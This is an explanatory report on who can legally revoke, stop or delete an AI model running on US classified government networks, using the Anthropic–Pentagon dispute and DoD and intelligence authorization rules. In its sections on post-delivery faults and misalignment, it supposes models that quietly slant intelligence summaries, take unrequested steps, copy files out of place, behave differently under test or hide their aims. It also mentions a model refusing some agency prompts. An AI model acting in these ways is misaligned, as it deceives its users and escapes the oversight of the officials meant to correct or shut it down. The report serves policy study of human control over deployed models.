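# Who can legally shut off an AI model running on US classified government systems

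## How a model reaches a classified system and what shutting it off means

Since 2024, US defense and intelligence agencies have run commercial AI models on the closed computer networks where they keep secret information. The best-documented case is Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Scientific American reports that Claude was, by public accounts, the first such model inside US classified systems. According to CNA, OpenAI made a deal on February 27, 2026 to put its technology on the Pentagon's classified network. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reported that Google and xAI were also seeking classified work. Any agency that runs such a model may one day need to turn it off, and the company that built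 it may learn of the reason before the agency does.

Most people use these models through an online service, which sends their requests to servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can monitor that traffic for signs of harm and can close an account in seconds. But the model itself is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without any connection to the developer. An operator does this by loading the weights onto the chips and opening an endpoint, the running service to which people and software send their requests.

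The US government classifies information by the damage a leak would do. A leak of Secret information could cause serious damage to national security, and a leak of Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. Each level has its own networks, terminals and data centers, with no open route to the public internet. Data enters through guarded transfer points or on storage media carried in by cleared staff, and leaves under still tighter control. Using a model on classified material therefore requires copying its weights into the classified network and running it on machines there.

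Classified government networks are legally national security systems, a category Congress defined in 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(6) to include government systems used for intelligence, command of military forces, weapons and classified work. Generally, nothing runs on one until an authorizing official, a government officer assigned that duty, accepts the risk in writing. This document, called an authorization to operate (ATO), usually has conditions and an end date. It covers a defined set of components, called the authorization boundary.

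A model needs separate approval for each environment, so approval for an unclassified system does not cover a Secret or Top Secret network. In June 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, and the Department of Defense approved Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the order in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

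### From Anthropic to an analyst's screen

In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a defense software company, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to their press release, reprinted by TechPowerUp (2024), Claude was part of Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. The model ran through Amazon's SageMaker service, in a Palantir environment that the Defense Information Systems Agency had accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers material up to one step below Top Secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). According to a secondhand report by BGR, a technology news site, Claude was also running in Amazon's Top Secret cloud by early 2026, and Pentagon staff reached it there through Palantir products such as the battlefield management tool Maven.

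Anthropic trains the model and keeps the original file. It offers national security customers a separate line of models, Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. When Anthropic publicly announced the line that June, The Washington Times (2025) quoted the company as saying that access was limited to people who work in classified environments. Anthropic gives a copy of the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ends with that handover.

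Cloud providers and the department then test the copy before it is used operationally. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic only responds to the department's feedback and requests, and does not run or supervise the tests. After approval, the model runs in the cloud operator's classified region, a cluster of data centers that cleared staff maintain. Analysts use the model through Palantir's software, which sends requests to the endpoint in that region.

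| Party | Copy of the weights | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | Keeps the original; has no access to the delivered copy | With Palantir as platform partner; from July 2025 also directly with the department |
| AWS (cloud operator) | The delivered copy sits on its machines | With the owner of the cloud account, which may be Palantir or an agency |
| Palantir (prime contractor) | Runs the delivered copy in its own accredited environment | With the agency as customer; with Anthropic and AWS as suppliers |
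| Agency | Needs none of its own to use the model | With Palantir, and often with a cloud operator as well |

The AWS row is partly inference. A model can run only where its weights are, so the delivered copy must be on Amazon's hardware. Which company's staff can open, copy or erase it depends on how the companies have set up the account and who holds the encryption keys.

The contracts follow a different path from the model file. Palantir and the other platform partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, and those terms reached the Pentagon through them. In a memorandum of March 2026, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use that, he said, its "existing contract with our Prime contractor" clearly allowed. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also awarded Anthropic a direct two-year agreement,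 worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. Other defense contractors build Claude into their own products. An agency may therefore depend on several copies or endpoints with no single contract covering them all.

### Four degrees of "off"

On February 27, 2026, during a dispute over contract terms, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California collected examples of the quite different ways agencies carried out this instruction. Most come from civilian agencies, but an agency could take the same steps on a classified network.

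Blocking users' access is the mildest way to shut off a model. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks, the Office of Personnel Management cut its staff off from Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until further guidance. An administrator changes a firewall rule or disables accounts so that the affected users can't reach the model, but the model keeps running. Software that still has a route to the endpoint and valid credentials can keep calling it, including automated agents that nobody is monitoring. Lifting the block can take minutes.

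When the operator stops the endpoint, the weights are cleared from the chips' memory and every request fails, whether a person or a program sent it. An agent halfway through a task loses the model that was choosing its next step, though any ordinary script it has already launched may keep running. The weights stay in storage, so the operator can start the service again. Users can hardly tell a stopped endpoint from a block. Within a week of Trump's order, Anthropic's models were "no longer available" in the Treasury Department's environment, which could describe either.

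To withdraw authorization, the authorizing official cancels the written acceptance of risk. The model then loses its permission to run inside that boundary, but someone still has to stop it. An identical copy inside another boundary, under another official's authorization, keeps its permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withheld permission in advance on February 28, when it denied a request to authorize a Claude model.

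Deleting every copy of the weights is the hardest kind of shutoff to complete and verify. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered something close to it on March 5, 2026, in a memorandum that gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Full compliance with such an order might still leave a cloud operator's backup, a copy that serves an agency outside the department, or a version that a contractor has adapted. Anthropic has the original, so deletion removes the model from the government's possession without destroying it. Deletion can also destroy evidence. If a contractor has modified the delivered version, investigators need that exact file to learn why it misbehaved.

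When a model is doing damage now, disabling its endpoint matters most. Revoking its authorization and deleting the model matter more for whether anyone may, or can, restart it later.

### Authority, ability and the power to compel

"Who can shut it off?" can refer to three kinds of power. The decision right is the authority to decide that the model stops, and others are bound to obey that decision. The ability to carry it out often belongs to a different person, who has the administrator's credentials and the clearance to use them. Someone may also be able to make another party act, through a chain of command, a contract or a court order.

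A cleared engineer at the cloud operator might be able to stop an endpoint in a minute without having the right to do so, and acting on personal judgment could put the employer in breach of contract. An authorizing official has that right but may never have logged in to the system. An agency head can give orders to that official, but a private company's engineers do not work for the agency, so any demand on them must be based on a contract clause or a statute.

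Anthropic's usage policy gave it a contractual right to forbid certain uses, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not enforce the policy by technical means and had no way to reach or shut down a deployed model. On February 27, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was shutting Anthropic out of military business, and in the same post declared that the company would keep serving his department for up to six months. He had authority over what his own staff used, but whether he could force an unwilling company to keep supplying them is a separate legal question.

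### Faults that appear only after delivery

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend, and its behavior in tests may give no sign of this. Examples include an agent that takes steps nobody asked for in order to finish a task, and a model that quietly slants its summaries of intelligence reports. An unwelcome answer is not always a sign of misalignment. In 2025 a version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the product was a poor match for the agency, which was using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

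The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that large language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that this danger grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, a deployed model cannot degrade or change on its own. A flaw in the weights discovered in the sixth month was therefore there on the first day. Testers can miss such a flaw if their prompts differ from live work, if it appears only with tools or data on the classified network, or if the model behaves differently when tested. Developers also keep studying their models after release, and Anthropic might find a flaw in its own copy, or in a closely related commercial model, that the government's testers never saw.

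Anthropic cannot quickly repair a flaw in a deployed model. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, because Claude cannot be patched like an ordinary program, and the replacement has to go through security testing and evaluation again. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The company may therefore have good evidence of a flaw without knowing whether it is causing harm, while the agency may notice odd results but be unable to trace them to the weights. Until a replacement is ready, the agency can only use the model less or turn it off.

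### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Much of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from one conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses," a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that allows an agency to exclude a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26, and Trump and Hegseth announced the ban the next day. Formal designations followed in early March under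 two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and led to two lawsuits, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic filed both on March 9. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the § 3252 designation on August 27. On September 25 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

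## The authorizing official withdraws permission to operate

The authorizing official accepts the risk of running a system on a classified network and can withdraw permission after deciding that the risk has become too high. The official doesn't need a court order, the developer's consent or proof that anyone broke a contract. The dispute over Anthropic involved a president, a cabinet secretary and two federal courts, but stopping a system on a classified network normally requires none of them.

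### The rules for classified systems

The authorization process comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes security standards for federal computer systems. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), an agency works out how much harm a system's failure could do, chooses and installs safeguards, tests them, decides whether to authorize the system, and then monitors it for as long as it runs. NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems, including classified networks, only if the officials who set policy for those systems approve them.

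In Instruction 8510.01, DoD (2022) adopted the NIST process for all its systems, including national security systems, and added rules of its own. The intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, dates from October 2024. It covers systems that handle Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is intelligence that requires special approval to see even with a clearance. It also covers other systems that the intelligence agencies operate and the national intelligence budget mostly pays for. A model on a Secret military network would normally come under the DoD instruction, while a model that reads intercepted messages in a Top Secret region would probably come under ODNI's directive.

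### Who holds the office

Under the DoD instruction, the head of each component, such as a military department or a defense agency, must appoint an authorizing official for every system that runs within the component or on its behalf. The official must be a government employee, so nobody at Anthropic, Amazon or Palantir can hold the post, even for a system their company built and runs. Officials also need training and expertise in the technology they authorize. The head of an intelligence agency likewise designates one or more authorizing officials, who must be government employees. The post should normally go to the agency's chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of its computer systems.

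A DoD authorizing official can have a representative analyze risks, choose assessors and handle reports, but must personally decide whether to authorize a system. In an intelligence agency, the authorizing official can appoint a delegated authorizing official to make that decision, but only for systems where a security or privacy breach would do low or moderate harm. If a breach could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect, the authorizing official must make the decision. A model that drafts intelligence assessments for military commanders would probably fall in that category.

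### From a first doubt to a stopped system

NIST recognizes four kinds of authorization decision, according to a copy of its guidance on the website of Rise8, a software company. An authorization to operate lets a system run. A common control authorization approves safeguards that many systems share, such as a data center's guards and firewalls. An authorization to use lets an agency rely on a system that another organization has already approved. A denial of authorization means a system may not start, or must stop if it is already running. DoD's list also includes an interim authorization for testing and an authorization with conditions. In the intelligence agencies, the authorizing official must mark each system as authorized, authorized with conditions or not authorized, and explain the reasons and any limits in writing.

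Permission to run is always provisional. In the military, a system's managers must keep reporting changes and weaknesses to the authorizing official while assessors keep testing the safeguards. The program manager, who is responsible for acquiring and maintaining the system, oversees a review at least once a year. The National Security Agency supplies threat reports, and Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations on computer networks, makes sure decision-makers know about significant risks. Any of this can prompt the official to reconsider the authorization. A significant modification also sends the program back to the risk process, and replacing one version of a model with another would presumably count. Most authorizations have an end date, so an official who would rather not revoke one can decline to renew it.

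Under DoD's instruction, an authorizing official may downgrade or revoke an authorization "at any time if risk conditions or concerns so warrant." The instruction sets no minimum standard of evidence and doesn't require the official to warn the developer or hear its side. ODNI's directive has no equivalent sentence on revocation, but it makes the official responsible for deciding how much risk is acceptable and requires agencies to monitor their systems continuously. An official who learns that a running system has become too risky could presumably issue a new decision marking it "not authorized for operation."

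Someone then has to turn the system off. In the military, component heads may operate only systems that have a current authorization. The program manager must enforce the authorizing official's decisions on hosted and connected systems, and the system owner must manage the system as the official directs. In a commercial cloud region, they need the cloud operator's engineers to shut the system down, so how quickly that happens can depend on the contract. DoD requires its components to include the necessary security terms in their contracts. If a contract doesn't cover shutdown, the agency can still cut off its own users' and software's access to the endpoint, but it may have to negotiate before the operator stops the model.

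How fast this must happen depends mostly on the official. The DoD instruction sets no deadline in hours or days for stopping a system after revocation. It refers readers to a department website for the definition of each kind of decision, including denial, but only people with a department certificate or outsiders sponsored by the department can log in. Since every system must maintain a valid authorization, the safest reading is that a system should stop as soon as its authorization is revoked, unless the official allows time to wind it down. An official might reasonably allow a few hours if commanders were relying on the system during an operation.

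DoD authorizes whole systems. Software components and external services need a security assessment, but not their own authorization to operate. If an agency has approved a targeting tool that contains a language model, there may be no separate permission for the model that anyone could revoke. The official would have to revoke permission for the entire tool, or downgrade it to a conditional authorization that requires removing the model. Conditional authorization is probably better if the rest of the tool is useful without the model, but it takes more engineering, because someone has to find and disconnect every function that depends on the model.

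Nobody outside the government can demand a revocation under either set of rules. A developer, a cloud operator or a member of the public can send information to the authorizing official, who can ignore it. Neither set of rules includes an application form, a deadline for a reply or an appeal. Inside the government, the official's superiors can press for a revocation. The head of an intelligence agency remains ultimately responsible for every authorization that the agency's officials grant, and DoD appoints a principal authorizing official for each broad area of its work, such as warfighting or intelligence, to resolve disputes over authorization.

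### The Pentagon's 2025 overhaul

To speed up this process, the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct on September 24, 2025. It is built around continuous monitoring and active defense. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, a trade press report, described it as a replacement for the existing framework, which officials had vowed for months to "blow up." But in July 2026, Instruction 8510.01, which contains the old rules, was still listed in DoW CIO's *Library*, the web page where the department's chief information officer posts policies.

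The new phases seem to rearrange the old steps more than abolish them. The chart that accompanied the announcement, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, appears to place authorization in the fourth phase, when a system joins the department's network, and monitoring in the fifth, when it is in operation. AFCEA, an association of military communications and electronics professionals, reported in late 2025 that the release consisted of a two-page outline and a graphic, that the policy lacked detail, and that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan.

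That is weak evidence of any change in who may revoke an authorization. The authorizing official keeps that power while the instruction remains in force. The construct could still lead the official to use it sooner, because automated monitoring might show the official signs of trouble within hours, while a yearly review could take months. The monitoring would help with a misaligned model only if somebody had set it up to examine what the model does.

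### Whether misalignment is a valid reason

Neither Instruction 8510.01 nor Directive 503 contains the words "artificial intelligence." Both grew out of computer security, which traditionally aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. This means that only the right people can see it, nobody has improperly altered it, and it is there when people need it. A misaligned model can damage all three without an intruder, and it can also do harm that doesn't fit any of them very well.

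Any authorizing official would recognize a breach of confidentiality if an agent copied files to a place where they do not belong. A model that quietly slants its summaries of intelligence reports is harder to classify. A security team checking the database would find the reports intact, but analysts reading the summaries would get an altered account, which an official could fairly call a loss of integrity. It is harder still to classify a flaw that the developer has found in its own copy of the model but that has not yet caused any visible harm on the classified network.

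The DoD instruction leaves room for all three cases. Its glossary defines cybersecurity risk narrowly, as the probability of loss or harm from a cyberattack or breach, but an authorizing official must judge more broadly whether the risk to operations, assets, individuals, commands and the nation is acceptable. The official can also revoke an authorization over "concerns" as well as established risks. On a plain reading, this allows an official to revoke an authorization because of misalignment, although the rules don't list it as a reason and offer no checklist or threshold to cite in support.

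In the intelligence agencies, the argument for revocation needs an extra step. ODNI tells its officials to base their decisions on security and privacy assessments and on the harm a breach would do, measured by the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that behaves badly on its own may not look like a breach. But the main goal of ODNI's directive is to protect an agency's ability to perform its mission, and officials must also weigh operational performance, civil liberties and other policy requirements. An official could use that goal to justify revoking permission for a model that misleads analysts, since it harms the mission directly, though a skeptical colleague could reply that this is a quality problem for the model's users to sort out.

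Newer guidance only partly fills the gap. Encryption and multi-factor authentication, two of the protections in DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets*, keep intruders out but do nothing about a model that the agency installed on purpose. The department's CIO also publishes an AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which, judging by its title, adapts the security process to AI, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a separate directive on AI, number 505. The civilian standards institute's 2023 framework for AI risk addresses the problem more directly. Organizations that follow it should have ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign people to do it. An agency could adopt that advice for a classified model, but the framework does not require it to.

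In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI be "governable." Under that principle, the department committed to designing its AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. The phrase "unintended behavior" describes a misaligned model better than any wording in the authorization rules.

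The principle applies to the department and the people who design and build AI for it. It requires an off switch, but it does not specify who must use the switch or how bad the model's behavior has to be first, and it does not entitle the developer to hold one. If the agency can have its cloud operator stop the endpoint, the department can reasonably claim that the model is governable, even though Anthropic has no way to reach it. Because the principle is a statement of policy, it gives an outside company little to enforce. It also does not bind intelligence agencies outside the department, such as the CIA. Its practical value may be that an authorizing official could use it to ask a system's owner, before approving the system, to show that the model can be turned off and how long that takes.

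### One model, five agencies

Suppose a cloud operator runs one copy of a model behind one endpoint in a Top Secret region. Analysts at five intelligence agencies use it through their own agencies' software, and each agency's authorizing official has approved that software as a system. A sixth official has authorized the region. If the region is a shared service for the whole intelligence community, the sixth official is either the community's CIO, at ODNI, or someone at the agency providing the service to whom the CIO has delegated the role.

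The five agencies' systems inherit the data center's guards, power supply and network defenses from the region, so the agencies do not each inspect them. ATO Pathways' *CA-6* reproduces the governing security control, which calls for one senior official to authorize the shared protections and another to authorize each system that relies on them. Before a system starts, its own official must accept the inherited protections, so each agency's authorization depends partly on someone else's work.

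Agencies often rely on each other's testing, too. Under ODNI's reciprocity rules, an agency should accept another agency's security and privacy assessment as far as practical, without repeating the tests, unless its own authorizing official thinks more are necessary. It should still test whatever is configured differently in its own environment. DoD also tells its officials to promote reciprocity. This saves a lot of time, since five agencies would otherwise run nearly the same tests on the same model. But if one team misses a flaw, all five agencies can end up authorizing the model without knowing about it.

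The effect of a revocation depends on whose official issues it.

| Who revokes | What loses permission to run | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One agency's official | That agency's system | The endpoint and the other four agencies' systems |
| All five agencies' officials | All five systems | The endpoint, with no authorized users, and the rest of the region |
| The region's official, for the model service only | The endpoint, and so all five agencies' use of it | The rest of the region |
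| The region's official, for the whole region | Everything in the region | Copies of the model in other regions |

When an agency's authorizing official revokes an authorization, the system owner has to stop the system. If the official only downgrades the authorization, the owner has to disconnect the model from the system. The other four agencies can read the decision, because intelligence agencies share their authorization documents, but no clause requires them to follow it. Reciprocity only encourages officials to rely on one another's approvals and assessments.

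Analysts at the agency that revoked permission will still receive reports from the other four agencies, and the model may have helped write them. ODNI warns in general terms that when one agency accepts a risk, all of them effectively accept it. An agency that finds another's decision unacceptable can refer the matter to the intelligence community's CIO, who mediates. If mediation fails, the CIO makes a recommendation to the head of the agency concerned, who can reject it.

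If all five officials revoke permission, no analyst may use the model, but it can remain loaded, and the region's authorization is still valid. The endpoint stays running but idle until whoever controls the cloud account tells the operator to stop it. A sixth agency could obtain its own authorization and start sending requests the next day.

The region's official can stop everyone there from using the model at once by revoking the region's whole authorization, but that would also shut down every unrelated system in the region, perhaps including ones that people's lives depend on. A sensible official wouldn't do that because of one faulty model. Withdrawing approval for the model service alone would be far more proportionate, but the region's official can do so only if the service is inside the region's authorization boundary, as it would be if the cloud operator offered the model to all its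 customers. If a prime contractor such as Palantir had loaded the model into an environment with its own authorization, the region's official would have no separate approval to withdraw, and the official responsible for the contractor's environment would decide.

Revoking authorization does not delete the model's weights in any of these cases. Disposing of a system is a separate task in the DoD process, and it falls to the program manager or system owner. Until someone does it, restoring the model takes only a new authorization and an engineer to restart the endpoint. This makes it easy to restore a model after a false alarm, but also to restore a dangerous model whose flaw is real.

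### Why an official may leave a faulty model running

Authorizing officials often belong to the organization that needs the system. DoD's instruction recommends choosing them from the senior leaders of the organizations that own the business or mission, not just from the CIO's staff, so that they balance security against operational needs. The commander of US Strategic Command, who is responsible for the nation's nuclear forces, is also the authorizing official for nuclear command, control and communication systems.

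There is a good case for this arrangement, because turning off a system can also be dangerous, and a security specialist with no part in the mission may not appreciate what its users would lose. But if an official stops a popular model, the official's own colleagues feel the loss that day, while the harm from leaving it running may be small, hard to trace or felt mainly by another agency. Officials therefore seem likely to lean toward waiting, particularly when the evidence is a developer's warning about behavior that nobody at the agency has seen. Making the agency's CIO the usual authorizing official, as ODNI does, puts some distance between the decision and the model's daily users but keeps the decision inside the agency.

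Even an official with no such bias may lack evidence. The documents DoD requires for an authorization are a security plan, a security assessment, a plan for fixing known weaknesses and the decision itself. None of them is primarily a record of how a model behaves. Tests of whether a system works well for its users come under a different instruction, so a worrying result could reach the program office without entering the security file. The risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor help the authorizing official only if someone at the agency reads them and passes them on. Officials must have relevant expertise, which is some protection, but an expert in cloud security may not know how a language model might conceal its aims during a test.

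The DoD Information Security Risk Management Committee can also overrule the official's caution by accepting the risk of an enterprise system, one meant for use across the department, on everyone's behalf. After that, an organization that receives the system "may not refuse to deploy" it. This rule prevents dozens of offices from repeating the same argument over a shared product. But it is hard to reconcile with the authorizing official's power to revoke permission at any time, and the instruction does not specify which prevails if the official discovers a serious problem after deployment. The official would probably have to take the evidence back to the committee while the model kept running.

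The most tempting mistake for officials may be to extend an authorization with conditions. Few systems are either perfect or catastrophic, so DoD lets officials authorize a system with known weaknesses, usually with a plan that lists each weakness and a date for fixing it. For the riskiest military systems, the component's CIO must also record agreement or disagreement before the authorization is issued. Conditional authorization works well for ordinary software, where the vendor can send a patch and an engineer can check that it fixed the weakness.

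Conditional permission works less well for a flaw in a model's weights. The official could allow the model to keep running for 90 days on condition that it no longer controls any tools and that analysts check its summaries against the original reports. These sensible limits might prevent most of the harm, but they depend on busy people continuing to check work that usually looks fine. When the 90 days run out, the flaw will still be there, the agency will have built more of its work around the model, and a second extension will be easier to sign than the first. Since Anthropic cannot patch Claude, only a newly trained model would remove the flaw, and nobody at the agency controls when it will be delivered.

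## Senior officials order a model removed or kept running

An authorizing official's superiors can order a faulty model shut off before its authorization expires, even if the official keeps renewing that authorization. They can also order the model kept running when the official wants to stop it. Which networks an order covers depends on who gives it, because no one below the President commands every classified network.

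### Orders inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon's chief information officer (CIO) sets computer policy for the whole department, and each military service has its own CIO. A CIO can tell components to remove a product by a certain date, as the Pentagon's CIO did with Claude in March 2026. One memorandum covers every system in the department, so nobody has to persuade each authorizing official separately.

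The CIO answers to the Secretary, who has "authority, direction, and control" over the department under 10 U.S.C. § 113. The Secretary can order any component to stop or continue using a model without first finding that the model is dangerous, although formally excluding a supplier as a security risk does require a finding. In Anthropic's lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said nobody disputed that the department may choose its own AI vendor. The Secretary's orders bind the intelligence agencies inside the department, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), but not the CIA.

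In an emergency, US Cyber Command could probably act faster than the CIO. It defends military networks, mostly through a subordinate headquarters that the Pentagon renamed the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command in 2025. Both commands can order military organizations to patch a machine, block a connection or take a system off the network, and routinely do so when they find a security hole or an intruder. The same kind of order could cut military users off from a model's endpoint, perhaps within hours.

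But Cyber Command mainly watches for hackers. A model that an agency installed on purpose and that sends no suspicious traffic may look normal to the command's analysts, so someone who knows about the flaw has to tell them. The command's orders also apply only to the military's networks, so they wouldn't shut off a copy of the same model that the CIA runs in its own environment.

### Orders that reach other agencies

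The Director of the NSA is also the National Manager for national security systems. President George H. W. Bush created the role in 1990, in National Security Directive 42, and for three decades the National Manager mostly set standards and gave advice. National Security Memorandum 8, which President Biden signed in January 2022, gave the National Manager power to issue binding directives. When these systems face a known or reasonably suspected security threat, the National Manager can send an emergency directive to the head of an agency that runs such a system. The agency must then comply, including on systems that a contractor operates for it.

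This directive is probably the closest thing the government has, short of an order from the President, to a single order that could stop a model on several agencies' classified networks. The Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department could all receive it on the same day. One officer has usually led both the NSA and Cyber Command, which would make it easier to coordinate the directive with orders to military units.

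The memorandum deals with threats to information security, so a National Manager could easily justify a directive against a model that copies files to the wrong place. A directive against a model that slants its summaries would be harder to justify, for the same reason that such a model gives authorizing officials trouble. The directive goes to the agency's head, who must still find the staff with the passwords needed to carry it out.

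The Department of Homeland Security can issue binding directives to civilian agencies under 44 U.S.C. § 3553, but the statute exempts national security systems, which include classified ones. In 2017 the department used a directive to make civilian agencies remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. If the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered agencies to remove a model, the State Department would have to take it off its ordinary office network but could leave an identical copy running on its classified one.

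The President can direct all of these officials and agencies, and doesn't have to use any particular form. President Trump used a Truth Social post to tell every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic argued in court that he had no statutory or constitutional power to do this. The district court rejected that claim on the fairly narrow ground that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. But it held that eight civilian agencies and the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in carrying out the ban. Most of the civilian agencies had issued their orders within hours, and the ruling came six months later.

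### Who signs a removal order under § 1323

Congress created a more formal route in 2018 with the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Under 41 U.S.C. § 1323, a council of officials from several agencies can recommend that the government exclude a supplier from future purchases, remove its products from existing systems, or both. The official who can turn that recommendation into an order depends on the system:

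| System | Who signs the order |
|---|---|
| A civilian agency's ordinary systems | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Defense Department systems, and other agencies' national security systems that do not handle Sensitive Compartmented Information | Secretary of Defense |
| Intelligence community systems, and systems that handle Sensitive Compartmented Information | Director of National Intelligence |

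For a model on a Secret military network, the Secretary of Defense would sign the order under § 1323. If the same model also processed intercepted messages in a Top Secret region, the Director of National Intelligence would have to sign a second order. These orders are binding, which gives the Director more power than usual. The Director coordinates the intelligence agencies but doesn't command them, and in a dispute over an ordinary authorization, the Director's office can only mediate and recommend.

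The statute lets the Secretary of Defense delegate the power to issue removal orders to the commander of Cyber Command, so the people who defend the network could also decide that a product must be removed from it. But the council must first notify the supplier and give it 30 days to respond. That wait makes much more sense for a company suspected of spying than for a model that has just started misbehaving.

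Misalignment also fits the statute badly, because the law defines supply chain risk as the risk that a person will sabotage or manipulate a product. If a model developed bad aims by accident in training, nobody sabotaged it, and its developer may be the one reporting the problem. Officials could argue that a misaligned model is easier for an enemy to manipulate, but an order from the Secretary or the National Manager would require a less strained reading of the law.

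Hegseth made his two designations of Anthropic under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and a different section of the 2018 act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Both statutes mainly control whom the department buys from. The government said the § 3252 designation excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. The CIO, acting through the department's chain of command, gave the instruction to remove what was already installed.

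### Ending a contract leaves the copy in place

A contracting officer, the government employee with authority to sign and end contracts, can cut off a supplier by suspending its work or terminating its contract. A stop-work order under the government's standard clause suspends work for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. The officer must then cancel the order or terminate the contract. Either step stops new deliveries, technical support and, after a settlement for work already done, payment.

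Neither step changes anything on the server. An installed copy of Claude can run without contacting Anthropic, so analysts could keep using it the morning after Anthropic's contract ended. They might not notice the contract had ended until they needed a newer version. Whether the government still has a legal right to use the copy is a separate question.

In March 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its own teams to pause any agency-funded work that used the company's AI. On a network with an installed copy of that AI, only the instruction to the teams would have stopped anyone from using it.

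Contracting officers also have less leverage when the developer is a subcontractor. An agency that gets Claude through Palantir has no contract with Anthropic to end, so the officer has to press Palantir to drop the model. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub," which seems to refer to this kind of arrangement. Ending Palantir's contract would eventually remove the model, but also the rest of Palantir's software.

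### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 2026. It gave the Department of War and agencies like it six months to phase out Anthropic's technology and required all other agencies to stop using it immediately. Hegseth's post followed a little over an hour later. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The military was relying on Claude to support its operations there, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

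A week after the posts, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's CIO, issued a memorandum giving components 180 days to remove Claude. The district court dates the memorandum March 5, while Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) dates it March 6. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used for Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

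On March 26 the district court temporarily blocked the government from carrying out the February directives and the § 3252 designation. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers by lawful means. On April 2, Davies signed a second memorandum, which restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense obtained both memoranda and found them almost identical, except that the new one no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk." Davies may have dropped the phrase to comply with the injunction.

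| Order | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | August 27 |
| First CIO memorandum, March 5 or 6 | September 1 or 2 |
| Second CIO memorandum, April 2 | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory notice, July 9 | September 1, for the laboratory's contractors |

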